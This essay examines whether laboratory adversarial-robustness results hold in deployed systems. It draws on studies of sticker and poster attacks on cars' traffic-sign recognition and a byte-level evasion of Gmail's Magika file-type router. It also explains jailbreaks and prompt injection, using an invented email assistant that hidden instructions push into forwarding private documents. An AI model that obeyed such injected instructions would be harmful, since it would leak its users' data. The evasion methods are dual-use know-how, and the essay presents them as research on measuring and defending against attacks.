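# Testing whether adversarial robustness results hold in deployed systems

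## Laboratory robustness results and what deployment adds

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model, or a system that contains one, keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. In 2004 two groups of researchers showed that a sender could craft messages that simple spam filters misjudged. In 2013 two more groups independently found an efficient way to do the same to neural networks, and thousands of papers have followed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes both findings.

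Most adversarial robustness research happens in a laboratory, where researchers have a copy of the model, choose the attacks and count how many succeed. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 88 papers on such attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on a real machine-learning system. A laboratory result alone cannot show whether it transfers to deployment, that is, whether it also holds in a system in real use.

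### What a robustness experiment measures

A robustness experiment needs a model, a threat model, a set of attacks and a way to measure results. The threat model defines what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions.

In an invented example, a company sells a language-model assistant that reads its owner's email and can forward documents. A tester writes 100 messages, each with hidden instructions to send a different private document to an outside address. In the tester's threat model, the attacker can send email, cannot inspect the model, and gets one try per document. The assistant sends one document, so the attack success rate is 1%.

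Allowing more tries raises the measured success rate even when the model and messages stay the same. If every message has a 1% chance of working each time, independently of the other times, and the attacker can send it 392 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. A tester who counts a document as lost after any success would report a rate near 98%, compared with about 1% if each message were sent only once.

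In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, while the second sampled only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from a different study and submitted each one, without disguise, 50 times to a version of Meta's Llama 2, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, a higher rate than most of the elaborate attacks in that study had achieved on Llama 2.

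The scoring matters as well. Somebody, or more often another program, has to judge whether each attack worked, and that judge makes mistakes. If the true rate is α, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Suppose the judge in the email example catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. A true success rate of 1% would then be measured as 5.85%. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the measured rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together, and that a tester can change it without changing the model.

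### Names for attacks and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a model misclassifies it or misbehaves. In image recognition the change is often too small for a person to notice. The most direct way to find one is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which small changes to the input change the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and instead sends inputs, observes the outputs and adjusts the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers.

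Another black-box method is to build the attack on a substitute model and then try it on the real target. Attack transfer occurs when an attack built against one model also fools another. It does not ensure transfer to deployment, because an attack that carries over from one laboratory model to another may still fail against any product, for reasons unrelated to either model.

An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. Many published defences looked strong until someone attacked them this way; Tramèr and colleagues got round 13 in a single paper. These failures are the best argument for white-box testing, even though few real attackers have a copy of the model. White-box testing shows how bad things could get under a given threat model, but it gives no limit for attacks that the threat model leaves out.

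A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give help it is meant to refuse. The user normally types it. A prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that a user types in directly. The user may well be the victim, for example when an attacker sends them the email. Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system, with permission, to find its failures.

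### What a product has that a model lacks

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington gave an early account of the deployment problem in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020). They examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, with full access to the code and models, and argued that the existing literature assumed the wrong attacker. Most papers on image recognition let the attacker alter every pixel by a tiny amount. In a product, the attackers who matter usually cannot alter the pixels at all, and those who can are not limited to tiny changes.

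The weak points inside the systems often lay in ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it processed data they could not handle. Yet attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. A laboratory test of one model can therefore understate the danger, because it misses weaknesses in how components are connected, or overstate it, because it lets attackers retry without penalty.

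Evtimov and colleagues' evidence is expert testimony. They name no product, do not quantify "often" or "seldom", and carried out the attacks themselves. They also judged that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop, but their own access to the code could not establish this claim about real attackers.

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe Facebook's spam defences in more detail. A spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, then checks on how the account got its access, then checks on the account's pattern of activity, before the post reaches the kind of content classifier that researchers attack in their papers. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. The first layer alone would stop an attack that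 depends on hundreds of rapid queries. An attack that fools the classifier may therefore fall short of system-level success, which means changing what the whole product does.

Real attackers also choose whether to attack and which method to use. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, has said that computing an adversarial example takes a criminal few resources compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale marks. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, held up videos or pictures of somebody else, or used deepfakes. Prosecutors said that a New Jersey man later wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Cases like these support the 2020 judgement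 about simple attacks, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

Users can also affect whether an attack succeeds in deployment. A spammer earns nothing until somebody clicks, and the email assistant might ask its owner before it forwards a document. Owners may read that question carefully or approve it without much thought. The assistant also may not always ask. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns of agents that ignore requirements for user confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and the real world, and calls for studies of real deployments that cover how different users interact with a system and the consequences.

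Products also change over time, sometimes slowly. Evtimov and colleagues found systems that stored a model's outputs and had to keep the old version running beside the new one until enough new data had built up. Engineers could not immediately replace the old model with a repaired one, so known weaknesses stayed open for long periods. Even if developers retrain a driving system to ignore images of road signs projected onto the road, the next attacker will look for an input that the retraining did not cover.

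### Four factors of harm

A standard way to put these pieces together is to write the expected harm over a year as a product:

expected harm = exposure × chance of an attempt × chance of success × damage

Exposure is the number of people in a position to attack, or the number of times someone is in that position. The chance of an attempt is the share of those cases in which someone goes ahead. The expression follows the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), which companies use to estimate losses from security failures. There, the four terms are contact frequency, probability of action, susceptibility and loss magnitude. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar expression: number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, probability of success, and damage per success.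 It covers criminals who use AI rather than those who attack it, but the arithmetic is the same.

A robustness experiment usually estimates only the third factor, under conditions the tester assumed. For the email assistant, a tester could report the same 1% success rate per message in deployments with very different expected harm. Suppose 100,000 strangers a year can write to its users, one in a thousand tries to steal a document, and each theft costs $5,000. If each of the 100 attackers sends one message, they succeed once on average, and the expected harm is $5,000 a year. If one stranger in ten were an attacker, the expected harm would be $500,000. If there were still 100 attackers but each could send 392 messages, each attacker's chance of success would rise to 98% and the expected harm to $490,000.

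A change in one factor can also change the others. In the FAIR Institute model, a rational attacker decides whether to act based on the value, effort and risk they expect. A defence that halves the chance of success may deter some attackers altogether, which makes it worth more than the laboratory figure implies, but it may also lead the rest to try twice as often. Estimating the benefit of a defence therefore requires updating the other factors in the expression as well as the success rate.

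Field data alone doesn't settle the matter either. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of empirical studies of cyber harm, shows how simple statistics can make higher security spending, or installing updates, look like a cause of more break-ins. This can happen when the companies that attackers most want to breach also spend the most on security. Woods and Böhme find that the level of security does help explain who gets compromised once a study accounts for threat and exposure.

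Data on the other three factors are scarce. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) rely on expert estimates because, they say, there are too few recorded harms from AI to check models of this kind against experience. Nine cybersecurity experts gave such estimates for the cybercrime study, and they disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of success. Part of this gap arises because a probability cannot exceed one, but the quantities they disagreed about most are still the ones that a robustness experiment does not measure.

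### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists have names for the ways an inference from a test can fail. The definitions below follow *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which takes them from a textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what researchers want to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts on political activities that a jailbreak study had used as harmful requests. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's usage policy for only one prompt; seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high jailbreak success rate on these ten shows little about safety.

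Internal validity is whether researchers can attribute a difference to the cause they name. The comparison of 89% with 31% has weak internal validity because the two attack methods differed in the number of tries as well as in technique.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings, versions of the system and outcomes. Most doubts about whether results transfer to deployment are doubts about external validity. According to Kaur, going from test to deployment requires enough trials, test inputs that represent what the deployed system will meet, and robustness that extends beyond the particular inputs tested. The second requirement is especially hard to meet when attackers choose the inputs, because they can choose whatever the test left out.

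A direct check would compare test scores with an accepted measure of the real outcome. This would test what methodologists call criterion validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its review because no such measure exists for the behaviours it covers. Robustness studies are slightly better placed, because break-ins, blocked messages and stolen money can be counted when somebody keeps records.

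### Ways to test transfer to deployment

Several research methods can supply the missing factors, and each gives a view of only some of them.

| Method | What researchers do | Factor they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on real products | Attack a product on sale or a live service with attacks of their own | Success, against the whole product |
| Measurement of real attacks | Collect attacks that outsiders actually made, from the web or from company logs | Attempts and the techniques attackers choose; success only if the logs record it |
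| Shadow deployment | Run a new system on live traffic and record its decisions without letting them affect users | Exposure, false alarms, and the attempts that the system flags |
| Prospective studies | Fix groups or predictions first, then record what happens | Attempts or success, depending on what they record |
| Incident studies | Start from recorded failures; in a case-control study, compare them with similar cases that had no failure and look back for what differed | Damage, and those successes that somebody noticed |
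| Practitioner field studies | Interview, survey or watch the people who run the systems | Exposure and the components around the model; attempts at second hand |
| User studies of reports | Show people robustness results and record what they conclude | None directly; they learn what readers assume about all four |
| Randomised controlled trials | Assign systems or people by chance to a defence or a comparison group | The change a defence causes in any factor they record |

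Random assignment avoids the problem that Woods and Böhme describe, because attackers' interest in a company does not affect whether it gets the defence. The results can still be distorted if the model is updated halfway through. Attackers blocked by the defence may also move on to the comparison group, which would make the defence look better than it is.

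## Traffic-sign attacks tested on cars on sale

Many new cars use a front-facing camera and a neural network to recognize stop signs and speed limits. The car shows these to the driver or, in more automated cars, responds to them. Since 2017, researchers have fooled such networks with printed patterns, reporting success rates as high as 92%. Nearly all of those rates come from tests of research models on the researchers' own computers.

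Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three of the published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands. They tried 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, and two worked. Few studies compare the success rates of the same attacks in the laboratory and on real products. Wang, Xie and colleagues also propose a testable explanation for the gap between the two rates.

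### The three attacks

All three attacks are meant to hide a sign from the car. The first version of the oldest, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), targeted classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image. Cars need detectors, which search a scene and mark where each object is. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), another team ran two standard detectors on the published pictures and videos of altered stop signs. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

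*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2018) then adapted RP2 to detectors. Its target, YOLO v2, divides each video frame into 361 cells, proposes five boxes per cell and gives each box a probability of containing a stop sign. A pattern hides the sign if it pushes the highest of these 1,805 probabilities below a threshold, 25% by default. Because a sign looks different from every distance and angle, the attack adjusts the pattern over many varied images until it works well on average.

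In tests that didn't involve a car, a poster made this way hid the stop sign in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. It also worked against Faster R-CNN, a detector that wasn't used to design it, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

The second attack, SIB, comes from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) and reached success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 metres. The paper also includes the reverse attack, which makes a detector report an object where there is none. Jia, Lu and colleagues designed the third attack, FTE, against a sign reader built on YOLO v5. Their paper, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), also reported success against a commercial system.

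### Thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues chose these three because they were the only hiding attacks that had been shown to transfer with physical signs, which gave them the best chance against a car. They could not inspect the cars' networks, so they built each attack on substitute models, once with YOLO v5 and once with Faster R-CNN, producing six altered versions of each sign. They used two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. Not every car reads both, so there were five pairings of car and sign, and six versions for each pairing gives the 30 combinations.

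The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons, and watched the car's display. They counted an attack as failed if the display showed the correct sign.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, or 6.67%. Attack transfer had averaged 51.6% in the original papers, which would have produced 15 or 16 successes. Both successes involved the stop sign on one car, which Wang and colleagues call C2, and both worked on all three runs. The laboratory rates therefore understated the danger for C2's stop sign and overstated it for the other four pairings of car and sign. FTE's reported success on a commercial system also did not extend to most of these cars.

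The two percentages measure slightly different things. A per-frame rate, like the one Eykholt and colleagues used, is the share of video frames in which a detector misses the sign. The tests on cars recorded what the display showed as the car drove past. A car's camera captures the sign in many frames during that time, and how the car uses those frames greatly affects the result.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

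Some of the cars remember a sign after detecting it. To test for this, Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid the sign and waited 60 seconds. A car with this memory was still displaying the sign at the end. In this design, which they call spatial memorisation, the car stores the sign's type and position until it has finished reacting to the sign, for instance by driving past it. The design makes sense in ordinary driving, because a lorry can block the view of a sign that still applies.

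The car's memory of signs it has detected is a serious obstacle to hiding a sign. If the car detects the altered sign even once, it remembers the sign for the rest of the approach, so the alteration has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car only has to detect it as real once.

Suppose an attack works with probability 0.9 at each of ten moments, independently. The chance of hiding a sign at all ten moments is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the chance that a fake sign works at least once is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or nearly 100%. Even a fake sign with a probability of only 0.1 at each moment would work at least once 65% of the time, which is still more often than the hiding attack would succeed.

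Treating the moments of an approach as independent is a simplification. They share the same print, light and much of the viewing angle, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. In the extreme case, where the pattern works either for the whole approach or not at all, hiding and faking both succeed 90% of the time. Correlation can close the gap between them but cannot reverse it, because hiding succeeds at most as often as it does at its hardest moment, and faking at least as often as it does at its easiest.

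Wang and colleagues turn the argument into two metrics for whole systems. They divide the approach into stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers in the minimum time it needs to store a sign. They take the laboratory success rate for each stretch, h for hiding and a for a fake sign, and combine the m stretches:

hiding succeeds = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

fake sign succeeds = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

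In the simplest example, an attack fails throughout the first of two stretches and works throughout the second, so the usual laboratory score is 50%. The real success rate is zero if the attack was meant to hide a sign, because the car had already stored the sign in the first stretch, and 100% if it was meant to fake one.

The usual score can therefore mislead people about which attacks are dangerous and influence how they design new ones. RP2 searches for the pattern with the best average result, but a hiding attack's success depends on its worst moment. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier work, they found that some design improvements that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added about one at system level. In one case, the usual score ranked a hiding attack and a fake-sign attack from the same paper in the wrong order.

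Rescoring cut the model-level success rates of two white-box attacks, RP2 and FTE, from between roughly 50% and 90% to 6.6% and 5.2%. Wang and colleagues report that SIB's rate fell much less, from 87.1% to 45.1%. The rescored figures are calculated from laboratory data, on the assumption of independence.

The formula for hiding implies that attacks should work better on faster cars. A faster car covers more ground while it stores a sign, so the approach contains fewer stretches in which the attack can fail. For example, if a car can first read a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to store it, the approach at 5 mph has about 13 stretches. An attack that works 90% of the time in each stretch would hide the sign on 25% of passes. At 25 mph there are about three stretches, and the figure rises to 73%. Motion blur might spoil the pattern at higher speeds, so speed could help or hinder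 the attack overall. But if memory matters as much as Wang and colleagues suspect, a test at 5 mph makes hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary road.

### How far memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues say only that spatial memorisation might be one major factor, and their results support that caution. Of the four cars, C1 showed no spatial memorisation but resisted every attack, while C2 has it and was the only car that any attack fooled. If memorisation were the main protection, one would expect C1 to be easier to fool than C2.

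Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. With the new metrics, the researchers put the success rate of black-box hiding attacks at about 13% in some cases, which is much closer to the observed 6.67% than 51.6% is. But other differences could also produce a low rate. Carmakers train their networks on their own data and use different cameras. Some systems may also use map data, as Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. Separating these causes would require testing the same car with its memory switched on and off, which probably only the manufacturer could do.

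Later parts of a driving system can also prevent an attack from affecting how the car drives. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), an earlier study found that attacks could blind a detector more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on a complete driving program with tracking, planning and control. The tests on the four cars recorded only what appeared on the display, so they cannot show whether a car would have braked or whether its driver would have seen the stop sign anyway.

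### How much weight the result can bear

Three runs per combination are too few to measure success rates precisely. An altered sign that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, and one that works 70% of the time would succeed on all three about a third of the time. The two combinations that succeeded every time may therefore have a lower true success rate. But chance cannot explain the overall result. If all 28 failed combinations worked half the time, only three or four of them should have failed on all three runs.

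The small number of cars is a bigger problem. Each car used the same camera and software for all six altered signs, so the study is closer to five observations than to 30. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is a lot of cars, but the result gives little information about the rest, and even less about other kinds of product, such as Gmail's malware scanner, where a laboratory attack did carry over.

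The researchers also made the altered signs themselves, following the published methods. If one of their versions was weaker than the original, its failure would make the car seem more resistant to the attack than it was. They tested only in bright daylight, so the results don't cover night or rain.

Outsiders will find it hard to check these results. Wang and colleagues listed five car models but tested only four, and did not say which one was the decoy or which model was C2. They withheld this to protect the manufacturer while it deals with the weakness, and they informed the companies. As a result, nobody else can repeat the test on C2 or find out whether a software update has fixed the weakness.

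The most important gap is that nobody adapted the attacks to the cars, which a real attacker could do. Zimmer and colleagues point out that an attacker may be a car owner, who can show the car altered signs and see on the dashboard how it reads them. Two of the six altered stop signs worked on C2, so an owner of that model might not need long to find one that works. An attacker who knew about the memory could also design a sign for the worst moment of the approach instead of the average.

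An attacker cannot choose which cars drive past, so the damage from a stop sign that fools only C2 depends on how many C2s use that road and how many of their drivers rely on the display. The 6.67% is therefore a fair guide to what happens when someone tries a published attack on an arbitrary car, though not to what a patient attacker could do to one particular model.

### Other tests on cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test in which engineers at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, tried to make a production car misread speed limits. They trained their own classifiers on photographs of German signs, altered speed-limit signs to fool those classifiers, and then tried the signs on the car. They at first expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool the car as well, so they tuned the attack to transfer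 better. In drive-by experiments the car misread the signs, consistently by their account. They tested only one car, and their aim was to have signs misread rather than hidden. But the result fits the idea that someone who keeps trying can find a reliable attack even when a random attempt rarely works.

Publicity for the 2025 conference paper by Wang and colleagues was more alarming than the data. The press release from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, described cheap stickers that could confuse self-driving vehicles and mentioned Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Autopilot. It omitted the 28 failures but included the point about memory, quoting Wang as saying that the design makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

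Some of the same researchers have since tested fake signs on cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like logos or street art but that sign-recognition systems read as traffic signs. Only 21% of the people surveyed thought the images showed a real sign. The researchers drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, moving the car away after every run to clear its memory. On 97% of passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist.

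This is the result to expect if the memory argument is right, and the contrast with 6.67% is striking. But it is only weak confirmation, because the attack method changed along with the aim. The new posters averaged 82.7% on eight research detectors, against 17.0% for SIB's fake stop sign, so they might have done well on the cars even without memory. A cleaner test would use one method to make both hiding and fake signs, then try them on the same cars. Ma and colleagues caution that two cars and two types of sign may not represent other models.

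They also ran a simulation that shows a limit of the formula for fake signs. One detection is enough only if the car still has time to react. The simulated car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older ones, including SIB's. It did recognise SIB's sign, but only at close range, too late to affect its decision.

Much of the newest work still doesn't test a car's own system. Zimmer and colleagues print a pattern on transparent film and project it onto a sign with an infrared torch, making it visible to cameras without an infrared filter but not to people. The equipment costs less than $50. In driving tests at 10 and 30 km/h, they measured success rates between 79.8% and 98%, but with a camera they had mounted at the rear-view mirror themselves. They have told Mercedes, Tesla and the camera-system supplier Mobileye about the attack. The Drive's *Research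 Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* covers a 2026 attack that uses printed commands against driving systems able to read them. The attack's inventors tested it in simulation and on a miniature car.

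## An evasion attack tested on Gmail's malware scanner

Google had published one of the models that Gmail used to check attachments, so researchers could attack it directly. In the car tests, researchers had to build their attacks on substitutes because carmakers keep their sign-recognition networks secret. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled the Gmail model offline in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. They then got one malicious PDF through the live service and helped Gmail deploy a defence. All ten authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and several had built the model they were attacking.

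### How Gmail routes attachments

Gmail's malware scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week, according to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). Running the most thorough checks on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail scans in three stages. First, a quick check looks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, one or more routers identify the file's type, and then a scanner that specialises in that type examines the file.

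One of the routers is Magika, a small neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, report an average F1 score of 99% across more than 100 file types. (F1 combines the share of each type's files that the model finds and the share of its labels for that type that are right.) They estimate that each day Magika sends scanners for Office documents several million files that older methods would have left unscanned.

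If Magika misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner built to find malicious Windows programs. The PDF scanner may work perfectly, but it never receives the file. This is the kind of weakness between components that Evtimov and colleagues described. Fratantonio and colleagues had themselves warned that attackers might evade Magika this way.

### What the offline tests measured

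For the offline tests, Nasr and colleagues used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised. Their white-box attack changed the bytes that most affected the model's output. In the first round, they ignored whether the altered file would still open, and changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify the file 90% of the time.

A broken file is useless to an attacker, so the researchers next changed only bytes that could vary without affecting how the file worked. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, which would be 70 files at ten per format. Under this restriction, changing 13 bytes was enough for the attack to succeed 90% of the time, and with no limit on the number of bytes it always succeeded.

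These rates measure how often Magika mislabelled files, not how often a scanner missed malware. Most of the test files were probably harmless, because they came from Magika's own test set. Some files in that set came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on each file, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded any that even one program flagged. This matters little for a test of file-type recognition, provided malicious PDFs look like other PDFs in the bytes that Magika reads. But it means the offline work doesn't show how the specialised scanners would have responded.

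### One PDF on the live service

Nasr and colleagues got permission from the Gmail team before sending anything, and they sent their malware only to accounts they controlled. They used a few test files to confirm that Gmail's routing behaved like the published model.

The full attack used a single malicious PDF. Besides running Magika, Gmail applies rules based on the file's name, and it appears to send any file labelled as a PDF to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The researchers therefore had to remove that label and evade older file-type tools as well as fool Magika. Gmail then delivered the file to their second account. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have to be persuaded to rename it, which makes the attack less useful to a criminal.

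One success is weak evidence of the success rate. Even if the attack worked on only 5% of malicious files, a single attempt would have a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding. The researchers also picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, instead of a random one, so that the signature check would not stop it.

Nasr and colleagues also do not report sending the same unlabelled PDF without the changes aimed at Magika, which would have been an important control. They state that Gmail would have sent that version to the right scanner and caught it. But if Gmail's PDF scanner would have missed it anyway, misrouting was not the reason the file got through. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack can be part of a successful delivery, but weaker evidence that the attack caused this one.

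The paper's abstract joins the two results, stating that the 13-byte change evades Magika in 90% of cases and "thereby" lets the researchers send malware over Gmail. The chance of delivery is really a product, with each term conditional on the stages before it:

chance of delivery = chance of passing the signature check × chance that all the routers are wrong × chance that the wrong scanner finds nothing

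The offline tests cover only Magika's part of the middle term. If a file had a 90% chance of fooling the routers but a 50% chance of getting past each of the other two stages, Gmail would deliver it 22.5% of the time.

### Why the attack carried over

A white-box threat model was realistic here because the published Magika had exactly the same parameters as the one in Gmail. Any change that made the published model misclassify a file would have the same effect on Gmail's. *Magika* (2024), Google's release announcement, mentioned that Gmail used the model.

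In offline tests of how much the shared parameters mattered, Nasr and colleagues trained a second model in the same way from a different random start, then built attacks on one model and tried them on the other. Changing ten bytes worked 35% of the time, compared with 90% when they attacked the target directly. But an attacker who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once could recover most of the lost success rate. Keeping the parameters secret would therefore have helped, though not for long against someone with plenty of computing power.

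This result and the 6.67% from the car tests do not show whether attacks carry over better to email than to cars. Wang and colleagues tried every combination and counted the failures, whereas Nasr and colleagues set out to show that one file could get through.

### What the fix shows

Nasr and colleagues tried several known defences before designing their own. The standard approach, training the model on attacked files, made it harder to fool but lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15. Having the model read a secret selection of bytes from each file kept accuracy high, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitute models could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

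The defence Gmail adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has ten or more, and adds less than a microsecond per file. Full encryption would make even nearly identical files look completely different, leaving the model no patterns to learn. After one round, enough structure remains for the model to recognise file types, but a substitute model trained with another key learns different patterns.

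To test the defense, the researchers simulated a well-resourced attacker who trains 512 substitute models with different keys. Attacks that changed 50 bytes now succeeded only 20% of the time.

The drop from 90% to 20% overstates the effect of the scrambling, because the attacker in the second test had also lost access to the production model. Comparing the new defence with the other secret models is fairer, and it still does well by that comparison, because training hundreds of substitutes no longer helps the attacker much.

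A bigger weakness is that the size of an attack is measured by the number of bytes changed. A criminal can change 50 bytes almost as easily as 13, because no human inspects the bytes and the file remains just as malicious. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes and that the protected model still makes mistakes when many bytes change, even at random. The 20% rate at 50 bytes is therefore not an upper limit.

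The test also left out attackers who learn from Gmail's responses. An outsider could send variations of the same email and watch which ones arrive. *FRAME* (2025), a method for rating threats to machine-learning systems, ranks this among the top threats to a malware classifier. Nasr and colleagues accept that a large search of this kind could still defeat their defence. Gmail might notice and block the account sending the emails, but they did not test that.

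All measurements of the defence were offline. Nasr and colleagues report that it is running in Gmail, but they don't report resending the PDF or comparing live traffic with and without the fix. They say in one passage that their attacks are unlikely to remain effective, and in another that none still work. The second claim is plausible for the files they made, which targeted a model that Gmail no longer uses, but they publish no live test of it.

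### What production data could add

Google has published figures from live traffic for other changes to Gmail. The document scanner it introduced in 2019 raised daily detection of Office files with malicious scripts by 10%. Google (2023) reported that a change to how the spam filter reads text raised spam detection by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%. When Magika replaced handwritten rules, specialised scanners could examine 11% more files. The detection rates are hard to check because Google did not explain in these announcements how it counted the attacks it missed, but the figures show that the company can measure a model's effect on real traffic.

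The most important missing number for judging the fix is how many people were attacking Magika before it. If nobody was, the fix has not yet reduced real attacks, although it may prevent future ones.

Criminals do try to confuse file-type checks. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public threat reports for polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once, and found 15 attack campaigns that used them. The attackers included a North Korean group and the makers of IcedID, a widespread banking trojan. A 2025 talk at the security conference hack.lu included a malicious file from 2020 that an older tool misidentifies and that Magika sometimes misidentifies too.

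None of these attacks required a copy of the model, which fits the claim that real attackers rarely compute gradients. A secret key probably offers little protection against them, because it is meant to stop someone from studying the public model to learn about the private one, while a polyglot exploits an ambiguity in the file itself.

Google could look for attacks on the public model by keeping it in shadow deployment and comparing its classifications with those of the protected model. The two models should classify a file differently if it was built to evade the public one. Google could then run all its scanners on the files that the models classified differently and count how many were malicious. Running both models together would also be more informative than comparing the months before and after the fix, because attackers change their files quickly. In 2020, 63% of the malicious documents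 that Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next.

This would miss any file that fooled both models. To find those, Google could send a random sample of attachments to every scanner, regardless of file type. A sample of one in 3,000 would be 100 million files a week. If one attachment in a million were a misrouted attack, the sample would contain about 100 of them each week, enough for Google to notice within a week or two if the number halved. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, noticing the same drop would take years. Google would not learn of a file that every scanner missed until somebody reported the damage.

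### What outsiders could have learned

Outsiders could have done some of this. In July 2024, a GitHub user showed Magika's developers a working program that the public model classified as an image with high confidence (lebr0nli, 2024). The developers replied that a newer version identified the program correctly, but that making Magika completely attack-proof was probably impossible.

Outsiders can also test live email services. In *Inbox Invasion*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for differences in how attachment scanners and email programs parse the same message. They tested the scanners of 16 email services, including Gmail and iCloud, and found 19 new ways to evade detection. Each service was vulnerable to at least one. Google acknowledged their report. In a 2019 case recorded by AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers built a copy of the model that the security company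 Proofpoint used to score emails, then used the copy to get messages past the original.

An outsider running such a test can see whether the message arrives, but not which router made a mistake or which scanner examined the file. Google's logs would show both, and could have settled whether misrouting let the PDF through, but Nasr and colleagues cite no such logs. They describe Gmail's handling of attachments as outside observers would, writing that a file "appears to be routed" to one scanner or another. An outsider with two Gmail accounts could have collected most of their published live evidence.

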